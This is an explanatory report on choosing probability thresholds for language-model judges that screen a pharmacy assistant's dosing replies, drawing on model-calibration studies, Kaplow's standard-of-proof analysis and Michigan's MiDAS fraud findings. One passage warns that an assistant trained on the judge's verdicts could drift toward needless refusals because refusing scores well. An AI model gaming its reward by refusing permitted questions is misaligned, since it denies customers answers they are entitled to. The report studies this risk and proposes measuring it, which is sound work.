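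None of the phrases was a legal standard, and a model may have learned more about "clear and convincing evidence" from legal texts than about "possible". But judges put that standard anywhere from about 60 to 85 percent, so even a model that had learned exactly how they use it would not have a single number to apply. The results are also a reason not to let the language-model judge report its confidence in words. Since models attach a higher number to "unlikely" than people do, a pharmacist who reads that a violation is "unlikely" will tend to assume a lower probability than the model's.

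### Percentages, costs and bets

If the instructions give the threshold as a number, the judge doesn't have to translate a phrase into one, and strong models seem to follow numeric thresholds fairly well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on three kinds of question, with 500 cases of each. The models had to decide whether a patient should be screened for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher result.

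For every case, the researchers collected 16 separate answers. Three were assessments of probability, one of them a plain number. One was a decision with no guidance about how sure to be. The other twelve were decisions at four thresholds, each worded in three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 10 percent in the kidney cases, the wordings were roughly these:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 percent
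- screen or don't, given that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one
- accept or decline a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not

A model that minimises expected cost should give the same answer to all three. Smolin and Wilder used all of a model's answers to estimate the probability at which it was as likely to act as not, and compared that with the threshold in the prompt. Of the weak, middling and strong models they show, the strong one, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference. The weaker models departed further, and their thresholds depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described in another way. Smolin and Wilder point out that someone who dislikes risk might reasonably do the same, but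 a company that has already included its dislike of a wrong dose in the costs doesn't want the model to add more caution.

The four thresholds were 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent. The company's 9.1 percent threshold for blocking a reply lies inside that range, but its 90.9 percent threshold for closing an account is far outside it, as are the three main legal standards. So the good result for GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't directly show whether a model told to require 90 percent would apply that threshold. The company could try to rephrase the high threshold as a low one, by telling the model to leave the account open if there is at least a 9.1 percent chance that the customer kept the rule. The two instructions are almost mathematically equivalent, but models often make mistakes on reversed questions, as the insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues found, so the company would have to test the new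 wording.

### When the stakes change the estimate

The study by Yamin, Wilder and colleagues covers high thresholds. It used 200 cases from 20 public datasets on topics such as loan defaults, student dropout and machine failure. Each case came with five pairs of error costs, which imply thresholds of 9.1, 16.7, 50, 83.3 and 90.9 percent. The researchers described each pair in eight ways, including an insurance premium, a bet, a lawyer's choice between a flat fee and a contingency fee, and a bare statement of which mistake is worse. No prompt stated the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

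The six models had roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware, which matters to a business that can't send customers' health details elsewhere. The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any costs, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence plus the costs and asked for a probability and a decision together.

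This design exposes two separate faults. A model can change its probability estimate when only the stakes have changed, and it can choose an action that its own estimate doesn't justify. The table shows how common each fault was before and after training. The last column excludes the variation that comes from asking a model the same question twice.

| Model's condition | Decisions that contradict the model's own probability | Shift in the probability once costs appear |
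|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | about 25 to 50 percent | 16 to 24 points |
| Untrained, reasons first | 5 to 8 percent for three models, 15 to 50 percent for the other three | 10 to 27 points |
| Trained, answers at once | lower for every model, but still 16 to 43 percent on unfamiliar kinds of wording | 2 to 12 points |
| Trained, reasons first | under 2 percent for three models on familiar wordings | smaller for four models, little or no gain for the other two |

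Judges that answer immediately cost the least to run, which makes them tempting for a company that checks every reply. In this test, such judges gave verdicts that conflicted with their own estimates at least a quarter of the time. The results combine all five cost pairs, so they don't show whether a threshold of 90.9 percent is harder for a model to apply than one of 9.1 percent.

The shift in probability is the more worrying fault when the threshold is low. In the running example, 900 of the 1,000 replies have a 2 percent probability of violation. If mentioning the harm of a wrong dose raised the judge's probability for those replies by ten percentage points, all 900 would be over the 9.1 percent threshold, and the company would refuse 882 customers who had asked for nothing forbidden. The study measured the size of the shifts but not their direction, so the shifts might instead push violations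 below the threshold, which would be worse.

Training reduced both faults. Yamin and colleagues treated each model's own average probability as correct and trained the model on examples of the action that this probability and the costs required. This teaches a model to act consistently with its own estimates, but it can't correct a bad estimate. Models trained to answer immediately applied costs almost as well on new subjects, but much less well when the costs were worded in an unfamiliar way. Three of the models trained to reason first did worse on unfamiliar wording than their untrained versions, which had also reasoned first.

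The same team's missing-cost test included the case of the struggling student. Half of the prompts gave both costs, and the others left out one or both. When untrained models answered immediately, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing on 11 to 43 percent of the prompts. A model that always claimed to have both costs would have been right on half. Letting the models reason, or showing them a worked example, helped the larger ones, but no untrained model scored above 87 percent.

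After training, five of the six models identified the missing cost at least 93 percent of the time, but the same models misapplied the costs on 12 to 27 percent of the complete cases. Results improved when one trained model checked whether the costs were there and another, trained only on complete cases, made the decision. For five of the six models, this split gave the best overall score, between 88 and 99 percent. A company with a fixed rule can use software instead of a model to check that both costs are on file.

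### Judges that may withhold a verdict

Instead of asking for numbers, a company could give its judge an answer such as "unclear" for cases where the evidence falls short, but several studies from 2026 suggest that models don't use such answers reliably.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models factual claims with evidence that human annotators had collected, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the annotators had marked as conflicting, four recent models chose "supports" or "refutes" 21 to 48 percent of the time, even though their instructions explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", told them not to reduce such cases to one side and gave three examples. When Xu replaced these instructions with a neutral list of the four answers, the rate rose to between 59 and 64 percent.

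One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for a long time. An earlier panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 percent. A rule that accepted only confident verdicts would have accepted this one. Xu found more generally that a confidence threshold couldn't separate these errors from correct verdicts.

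Xu asked the models in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers were reliable enough to use classified the evidence as two-sided for about two-thirds of the claims they had wrongly decided. Nobody has independently confirmed the annotators' "conflicting" labels, so some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of the evidence.

The assistant could easily tell a customer that it can't advise on personal doses, then add that someone of her weight usually takes two tablets. A judge that has to choose between "kept" and "broken" may focus on the refusal and report high confidence that the rule was kept. The company would learn more by asking the judge how likely it is that any part of the reply gives a personalised dose, because the refusal is no evidence against that.

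Xu also argues that deciding on a verdict is separate from authorising the system to act on it, and that something outside the model should do the authorising. Xu built a version that used a second model to look for conflicts and then applied a confidence threshold. It did better than the threshold alone, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The principle is sound, but moving a weak check outside the judge does not make it effective.

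Models show a similar tendency with legal citations. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether systems could match a case with its holding, the legal point the court decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one, so that the right response was to pick none. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of these questions. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The most cautious still picked a wrong holding 30 percent of the time.

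How often a judge withholds a verdict also depends on the model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), several models judged the same 300 claims on the same evidence. One gave a definite verdict on 203 claims and another on only 79. The models therefore required different amounts of evidence, and a company that switched from the first to the second would tighten its standard without deciding to.

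### Making the cut in software

A line of code that compares *p* with *p\** always applies the threshold, whether it is 9.1 or 90.9 percent and however harmful a wrong dose would be. This approach still requires the model's stated probability to be good enough to rely on.

A strong model's stated probability seems to carry most of the information that drives its decisions. Smolin and Wilder predicted each model's other answers from everything else it had said about the case, and then from its stated probability alone. For the best models, the probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. The test measures how well a model's probability matches its own behaviour, so a consistent judge can still be wrong about the replies.

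Decision models already work this way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using tasks where people had already given verdicts. In one task, the models checked chatbots' health advice against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Jev agreed with the human verdicts 77.1 percent of the time and the Decider 75.4 percent, while the language models ranged from 70.4 to 79.6 percent. The language models cost at least 16 times as much to run.

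For its yes-or-no question, Jev returns the probability of "yes", and a fixed rule counts anything over 50 percent as a "yes". The company also receives the probability, so it can apply a threshold of 9.1 percent instead. Rao and Callison-Burch found Jev's probabilities calibrated on the yes-or-no tasks, so that threshold would work roughly as intended there. When there are several possible answers, the fixed rule picks the most probable one, which can hide a serious risk. If a model gave 45 percent to "kept", 40 percent to "broken" and 15 percent to "cannot assess", the rule would pass the reply.

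A second model can be a poor check on a confident first one. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors on which Jev was most confident and found that 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated them, compared with the roughly half expected if the models had made their errors independently. But Demir found that accepting a language model's citation only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations. The company can find out which result applies to its own judges by having people label some of the replies on which both models agree.

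The harm from a wrong answer differs from reply to reply. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, while a wrong dose of an antacid seldom does much. This is one argument for stating in the prompt how bad each kind of error is, since the model can see which medicine the customer means. But software can use that information too, if the company asks the model to name the medicine as a separate question and keeps a table of how bad each error is for each medicine. If a missed violation were 100 times as bad as a needless refusal for the blood thinner and twice as bad for the antacid, the thresholds would be 1 and 33 percent. A pharmacist could check and correct that table, but couldn't do the same if the model weighed the harm inside its answer.

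### A working procedure

The company should ask the judge for the probability before mentioning the stakes. The prompt should include the rule, the conversation and the draft reply, but not the costs, the threshold, or what will happen to the customer after a flag. It should also leave out phrases such as "be especially careful", because they imply that one kind of error is worse than the other. The company can test whether such a phrase changes the probabilities by running the same replies with and without it.

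The judge's answers may vary too much for a single answer to be enough when a reply is near the threshold. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation came from the reasoning and half from the final answer. Averaging five answers from one piece of reasoning would therefore leave about 60 percent of the variance, while averaging five answers that each follow new reasoning would leave 20 percent. The company can save money by repeating the question only when the first answer is near the threshold.

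Some answers won't contain a usable number. In Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf cases, Llama 3.1 70B gave a readable response to all 16 questions only 63 percent of the time. The software can ask again, and if that fails, it should apply the default that the company has already chosen for cases with missing records.

The company's labelled sample for checking calibration needs many replies near the threshold. Suppose the judge gives each of 200 replies a 10 percent probability of being a violation, and 20 turn out to be violations. The true share of violations among such replies could plausibly be between about 6 and 15 percent, so the company can't tell whether it is above or below the 9.1 percent threshold. Narrowing the range to two percentage points either side of the estimate would take nearly 900 replies.

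If the probabilities are consistently wrong in the same way, the software can correct them. For instance, if only half of the replies rated 80 percent are violations, it can treat 80 percent as 50 percent. This change doesn't affect blocking, but it matters for the week of pharmacist-only answers, which requires 60 percent. The company should test the correction on labelled replies that weren't used to calculate it, and repeat the whole check whenever it changes the model or the wording of the question.

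The software then applies *p\** and logs the threshold, the model version and the question version, along with the probability and action it already stores. Suppose a reply with a wrong dose reaches a customer. If the log shows that the judge put the probability of a violation at 4 percent, the estimate was probably at fault, and the company should look for similar replies whose risk the judge underestimates. If it shows 12 percent and a threshold that someone had raised to 16.7 percent, the reply got through because the company had chosen to accept that much risk. The company can also use the stored probabilities to see how a different threshold would have changed the actions taken on last month's replies, without running the model again and perhaps getting different answers.

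## How thresholds change conduct, and the record of deployed systems

When a company replays last month's replies at a different threshold, it assumes that customers would have asked the same questions either way. But people who learn how a company enforces a rule may change what they do. This effect is central to Kaplow's *Burden of Proof*, which argues that the best standard of proof depends mainly on how people behave before any case arises, and so can't be found by weighing the two kinds of error in the cases that reach a court.

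### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow considers two kinds of act that leave similar evidence, one that harms other people and one that is harmless and useful. If courts accept weaker evidence, people who do either are more likely to be penalized. This deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts may turn away high-risk patients.

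In his basic model, people act if they gain more than the penalty they expect. The expected penalty is the chance of coming before a court, times the chance that the court finds against them, times the size of the fine. If a court lowers its threshold and the expected fine for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110, the change deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. People who would gain less were already deterred, and people who would gain more still act.

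Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 people are in that range. Each would gain about 105 from an act that costs others 300, so society is better off by 195 for each person deterred, or 7,800 in all. The lower threshold also raises the expected fine for a harmless act from 10 to 14. If 500 people who would have gained about 12 each now hold back, society loses 6,000, which is less than the 7,800 gained, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile. If 700 people held back, the loss would be 8,400, and the court should not have lowered it.

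This calculation does not depend on the probability that a particular defendant did the harmful act. It also leaves out the cost of the penalty, which is reasonable for a fine because a fine only transfers money. The best threshold can therefore be almost anywhere. Courts should require very strong evidence if many useful acts are at risk and the harmful ones do little damage and are hard to deter. They should accept weak evidence if the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little useful conduct to discourage.

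Successful deterrence can make a system look worse. The judge in the earlier example catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases. With 100 violators among 10,000 customers, it flags 90 violators and 99 innocent customers, so 52 percent of its flags are wrong. Suppose that fear of losing their accounts then reduces the violators to 10. The judge now flags 9 violators and about 100 innocent customers, so 92 percent of its flags are wrong, although it catches violations and wrongly flags harmless cases at the same rates as before. If the company responds by raising the threshold until the judge flags nobody, the violations may return. In Kaplow's extreme case, a system deters every harmful act, so the few findings it makes are all mistakes.

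That example also shows why many people would resist his conclusion. To keep the deterrent, the company would have to go on closing accounts that mostly belong to innocent customers. Kaplow treats the threshold as one tool among several, so the company could instead investigate every flagged account before closing it, or reduce the penalty.

Requiring stronger proof can even increase the number of mistaken findings. Suppose that 10,000 customers ask permitted questions about doses and the company wrongly closes the accounts of 2 percent of them, or 200 people. It raises its threshold and the rate falls to 1.5 percent. Another 5,000 customers who had been afraid to ask now do so, and the company wrongly closes 225 accounts out of 15,000. There are more mistakes, but each customer faces a lower risk and more customers get answers. Kaplow also describes a case in which mistakes increase without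 such an improvement. When police investigate only after a crime, a higher standard of proof can weaken deterrence, which leads to more crimes, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

### Whether anyone could set such a threshold

Allen and Stein object that courts could never gather the facts for Kaplow's rule. Trespass, for example, includes strolling across a field, parking there with a lover and using it as a waste dump, and dumping clean soil is different from dumping toxic chemicals. Each would need its own threshold, based on its own estimate of harm and benefit. Those estimates would go out of date as people learned the thresholds and adapted. Allen and Stein compare this to tax, where special rates for particular circumstances look attractive but dishonest taxpayers move between them.

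Kaplow concedes that the evidence for practical recommendations is not readily available, but he argues that the ordinary standard is no easier to apply properly. To decide whether a defendant is more likely than not liable, a court also has to know how often harmful and harmless acts come before it. Allen and Stein answer that courts compare the two sides' stories instead of using such base rates. Even if they are right about courts, a company that uses violation probabilities needs base rates, so Kaplow's point applies to it.

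Allen and Stein also argue that Kaplow looks at the standard of proof in isolation. Legal prohibitions already reflect the balance of harm and benefit, and the standard of proof only settles how readily courts enforce them. Someone who wants to protect useful conduct can change the prohibition. If the company fears that customers have stopped asking the questions the leaflet recommends, it can easily announce that such questions are always allowed. But customers may also hold back because they fear that the company will wrongly accuse them, and a clearer rule only partly removes that fear, so the threshold still affects them.

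### Customers, and an assistant trained on the verdicts

Blocking a reply is like licensing a drug, which Kaplow treats separately, so the cost formula is still a reasonable way to set the threshold for blocking. But the company may have set the cost of a needless refusal too low, at 1. If a refused customer also gives up on two harmless questions she would have asked later, each worth as much as the first, the cost is 3. With the cost of a false pass still at 10, the threshold rises from 9.1 percent to 3/13, or about 23 percent.

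The company can check this in its records by counting how many customers come back after a refusal. Customers whose replies were blocked may differ from the others in many ways, so the fairest comparison is between those whose replies scored just above the threshold and those whose replies scored just below it.

Closing accounts is closer to Kaplow's main case, because it punishes past conduct and other customers may hear about it. Closures probably deter few people, since someone who wants a personalised dose can ask a different assistant. The chilling effect could be larger among customers who depend on the company for repeat prescriptions. Both are guesses, but if they are right, the company should require more evidence than the cost formula gives.

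A company might also train the assistant on its judge's verdicts by giving flagged replies a low score. This resembles Kaplow's problem, because the threshold then influences which replies the assistant writes. A refusal contains no dose, so the judge should never flag it. If the judge often flags harmless answers, refusing is the safer way to get a good score.

That is only an argument from incentives, and a model of people weighing fines against gains can't show how far a particular assistant will move towards refusal. The company has to measure that shift. Checking the judge's verdicts won't reveal it, because an assistant that refuses needlessly still follows the dosing rule and correctly passes. The company should put a fixed set of permitted questions to the assistant before and after each round of training and count the refusals.

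### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide whether benefit claimants were guilty of fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. The agency wrote the rules, which it called logic trees, and a software company coded them.

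The program compared the wages that employers reported with the weeks for which someone had claimed benefits. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If a claimant missed the deadline, the program recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

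A person found guilty had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the program sent her a demand for the money with interest. It could then have her tax refunds seized, and after that her wages.

Some of the mismatches came from the agency's arithmetic. According to an earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the program took the income someone had received over a quarter and spread it evenly over every week of that quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Her $6,500, spread over 13 weeks, comes to $500 a week, so the program would treat her as earning wages in all eight weeks she claimed benefits.

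The consulting company CSG had recommended averaging only when the employer had not replied and the claimant had given no credible figures. It also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the result seemed too harsh, although that reluctance follows Justice Harlan's reasoning.

CSG suggested that the program propose a decision for an examiner to review, rather than decide on its own. An examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, so agreeing would have been easier. CSG also suggested that the questionnaire make clear that it concerned fraud and that the employer's information pointed to an overpayment. The agency's new form did neither, and it did not warn claimants that the agency would treat silence as fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately inform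 people that they were being accused of fraud.

In practice, the claimant had to prove her innocence against an accusation she might not have recognised. Fraud requires that a person received money she was not entitled to and that she meant to deceive. The program roughly estimated whether she had been overpaid and treated the intent to deceive as given.

Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. Suppose that 60 percent of fraudsters and 50 percent of honest claimants fail to answer a questionnaire. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which would raise a 15 percent probability of fraud to about 17 percent. Many innocent people had reason not to answer, because the questionnaires could arrive long after they had stopped claiming.

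Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the lawsuit, collected benefits until June 2013. Her former employer reported that she had left her job voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and the program posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not respond. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not responded, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails, so her case is not simply one of failed notice. But deleting emails from an agency she no longer dealt with is very weak evidence of what she had intended in 2013. The agency issued a new decision in her case in February 2017, after a settlement in another lawsuit required it to review such findings.

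An examiner's involvement did not necessarily mean that a person had weighed the evidence. Staff used the same logic trees as the program. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the records marked the decisions as "batch", meaning automatic, and showed the case passing through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

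### How many findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases. The agency's 2017 publication *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* gives the results for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
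|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent | 34,200 |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70 percent | 44,100 |

Two earlier figures are higher. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a 93 percent error rate among the first cases the state checked. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People chose whether to appeal, so the appeals may have included the strongest cases for reversal. The 85 percent figure covers far more cases, so it is the better estimate for the computer's findings.

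Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most reversals, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer's quarterly figures had misled the agency about when she had worked. Reviewers also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some people who did commit fraud probably benefited from this. The 85 percent is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not support. Because the agency had made the accusation, it should have lost all of those cases under an ordinary burden of proof.

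An agency that knowingly accepted fraud findings that were right only 15 percent of the time would be treating a missed fraud as nearly six times as bad as a false accusation (85/15 is about 5.7). The computer's findings fell far short of even the preponderance of the evidence standard. Those that went to an investigator were right 56 percent of the time, which barely meets it. The investigators may not have caused the difference, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

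Halfway through its review of the cases that involved staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency listed its reasons for reversals. The table takes these reasons from *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the last column adds what could have prevented each mistake.

| Reason for reversal | Share of 6,872 reversals | What could have prevented it |
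|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72 percent | Getting weekly wages from the employer |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15 percent | Reaching her before deciding |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5 percent | Reopening the case when it arrived |
| There had been no overpayment | 5 percent | Confirming the overpayment first |

The state's hearing office had sent back the remaining 0.5 percent. A stricter threshold would not have fixed most of this. The program gave no probability, and any confidence score based on treating averaged wages as real weekly wages would have been as high for its wrong findings as for its right ones. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* indicate that a data import problem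 also often caused the program to accuse people without all the information it needed.

The agency began refunding $20.8 million. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer, and State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement with people who said the agency had falsely accused them and seized their property. Like the rule on unsupported statistics in the bus cases, the law requires other evidence, however probable the discrepancy makes the fraud.

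### Alerts from learned classifiers

Michigan's program followed rules that a person could have read and objected to. Gun-detection cameras and face-matching software usually use classifiers that learn patterns from examples. The classifiers score each result, and somebody has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert.

On 20 October 2025, 17-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore when an AI camera system mistook the bag of Doritos in his pocket for a gun. Officers arrived with their weapons drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly connected her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia describe both cases in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, published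 in The Conversation. They note that vendors or police agencies quietly set the alert thresholds that help determine when police act. Courts, by contrast, use standards of proof that anyone can look up.

These two cases don't establish an error rate. Lungu and Johnson say that no public registry tracks how widely police use AI tools, so an outsider can't easily tell how many alerts are false. Most gun alerts would probably be false even with very accurate software. Suppose a school district's cameras scan 100,000 harmless objects a day and mistake one of them for a gun, while a real gun appears once a year. Even if the software never missed a gun, the district would get 365 false alerts for each true one.

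The software can still be useful. Showing a guard one picture a day takes almost no effort, so the threshold for doing that can be low. Sending armed officers is dangerous in itself, so it should require much stronger evidence than the alert alone, such as a person's judgment that the picture shows a gun.

Face matching has a similar problem. Software that wrongly matched one face in a million would produce about ten innocent matches in a database of ten million people. A match justifies checking whether the person has ever been to the place where the crime happened, but not jailing them on that basis alone.

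Lungu and Johnson suggest that developers test how the balance between missed threats and false alarms changes as the threshold moves. Engineers often plot this balance as a curve, and Kaplow uses the same curve for courts. The curve shows which combinations of errors a system can achieve but, as Lungu and Johnson say, not how much uncertainty society should tolerate. They want technologists to build systems that report uncertainty, which would help only if the people who receive the alerts know what a score means.

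The public can't object to a threshold it has never seen, but Allen and Stein's worry about people exploiting known thresholds applies to a company that announces exactly how its judge scores a message. The company could avoid most of this problem by publishing how strong the evidence must be before it closes an account, which kinds of evidence it counts and how often it has been wrong, while keeping the judge's prompt and scores private.

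### Auditing a threshold in use

A small check would have exposed Michigan's error rate early. The agency flagged more than 50,000 cases in less than two years, or over 2,000 a month. Suppose that in the first month it had picked 50 findings at random and had someone examine each one from the beginning, calling the claimant and asking the employer what the claimant earned each week. At the error rate the agency later measured, about 42 would have been wrong, which is enough to show that the true rate was between roughly 70 and 92 percent.

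The sample has to be random because appeals miss many wrong verdicts. Michigan resolved only 4,955 of these fraud cases, about 7 percent, through appeals, and the agency later reversed 70 percent of the findings in the remaining cases. Many claimants had not learned of the accusation until the deadline for appealing had passed. A company should therefore count the customers who never open its notices and the verdicts it reached only because someone did not reply. If either number is high, a low appeal rate is not evidence that the verdicts are correct.

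Appeals still help identify what went wrong. Claimants in Michigan often gave facts at hearings that the agency had never had. If customers win because the judge misread a conversation, the company needs a better judge or better instructions. If they win because of facts that were not in the record, the company needs to collect more evidence before it acts.

The company also has to check its human reviewers. In the Michigan files, a decision made in seconds at night was a clear sign that no examiner had considered the case. The company can record how long each reviewer spends on a case and how often she overrules the judge. It can also include in her queue some flagged replies that it knows are harmless. A reviewer who confirms most of those flags is approving whatever verdict the judge gives.

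Michigan's review covered only cases in which the agency had alleged fraud. It could count false flags but not the frauds the program had missed, so nobody can calculate the program's error ratio for those years. An agency that makes too many false accusations can also pay many ineligible claims. Michigan's agency made this second error on a large scale years later, during the pandemic. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) puts payments on ineligible claims at more than $245 million between January 2020 and October 2022. An audit reported by Bridge Michigan estimated $10.2 billion, but that figure includes people who were only potentially ineligible. The automatic fraud findings had ended long before, so these payments can't be used to estimate how many frauds the program missed. They show why an agency recently embarrassed by false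 accusations should also check the claims it approves.

Checking passed replies takes more work because violations among them are rare. Suppose the company's judge passed 90,000 replies last month, giving 80,000 a violation probability below 1 percent and 10,000 a higher one. People check 200 replies from the first group and find 1 violation, then check 400 from the second and find 12. Each checked reply stands for 400 in the first group and 25 in the second, so the company estimates that the judge passed 400 + 300 = 700 violations.

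Most of the uncertainty comes from the replies that looked safe. With 1 violation in a sample of 200, that group could plausibly contain about 10 to 2,200 violations. If the company checked only the doubtful passes, it would never find a kind of violation that its judge consistently misses, so it should spend much of its effort on replies that the judge rated safe.

The company can then compare the errors it finds with the errors it should expect from its judge's probabilities. If *p* is the judge's probability that a reply is a violation, the expected number of false passes is the sum of *p* over the passed replies, and the expected number of false flags is the sum of 1 − *p* over the flagged replies. In the running example of 1,000 replies, blocking at 9.1 percent should produce 18 false passes and 50 false flags, a ratio of false passes to false flags of 0.36. If people find 45 false passes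 and 50 false flags, the ratio is 0.9. The threshold is still right because the costs have not changed. But the judge gave 900 replies a 2 percent chance of violation when the figure should have been 5 percent, so the company needs a better estimate of their risk.

This use of the error ratio differs from aiming for a fixed ratio, which DeKay showed to be a mistake. Kaplow's argument gives another reason to expect the ratio to change, since customers respond to enforcement. The company should therefore track how many permitted questions customers ask and how many violations they attempt, along with the errors. If false flags make up a growing share of all flags, but the judge catches the same share of violations and wrongly flags the same share of harmless cases as before, customers may be breaking the rule less often.

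Finally, the company should decide in advance which result would make it stop closing accounts automatically. Its 90.9 percent threshold allows at most about one closure in eleven to be a mistake, or between four and five on average in a random sample of 50. At that rate, only about one sample in 75 would contain 10 or more mistakes. The company could hand all closures to people as soon as a sample contains 10.
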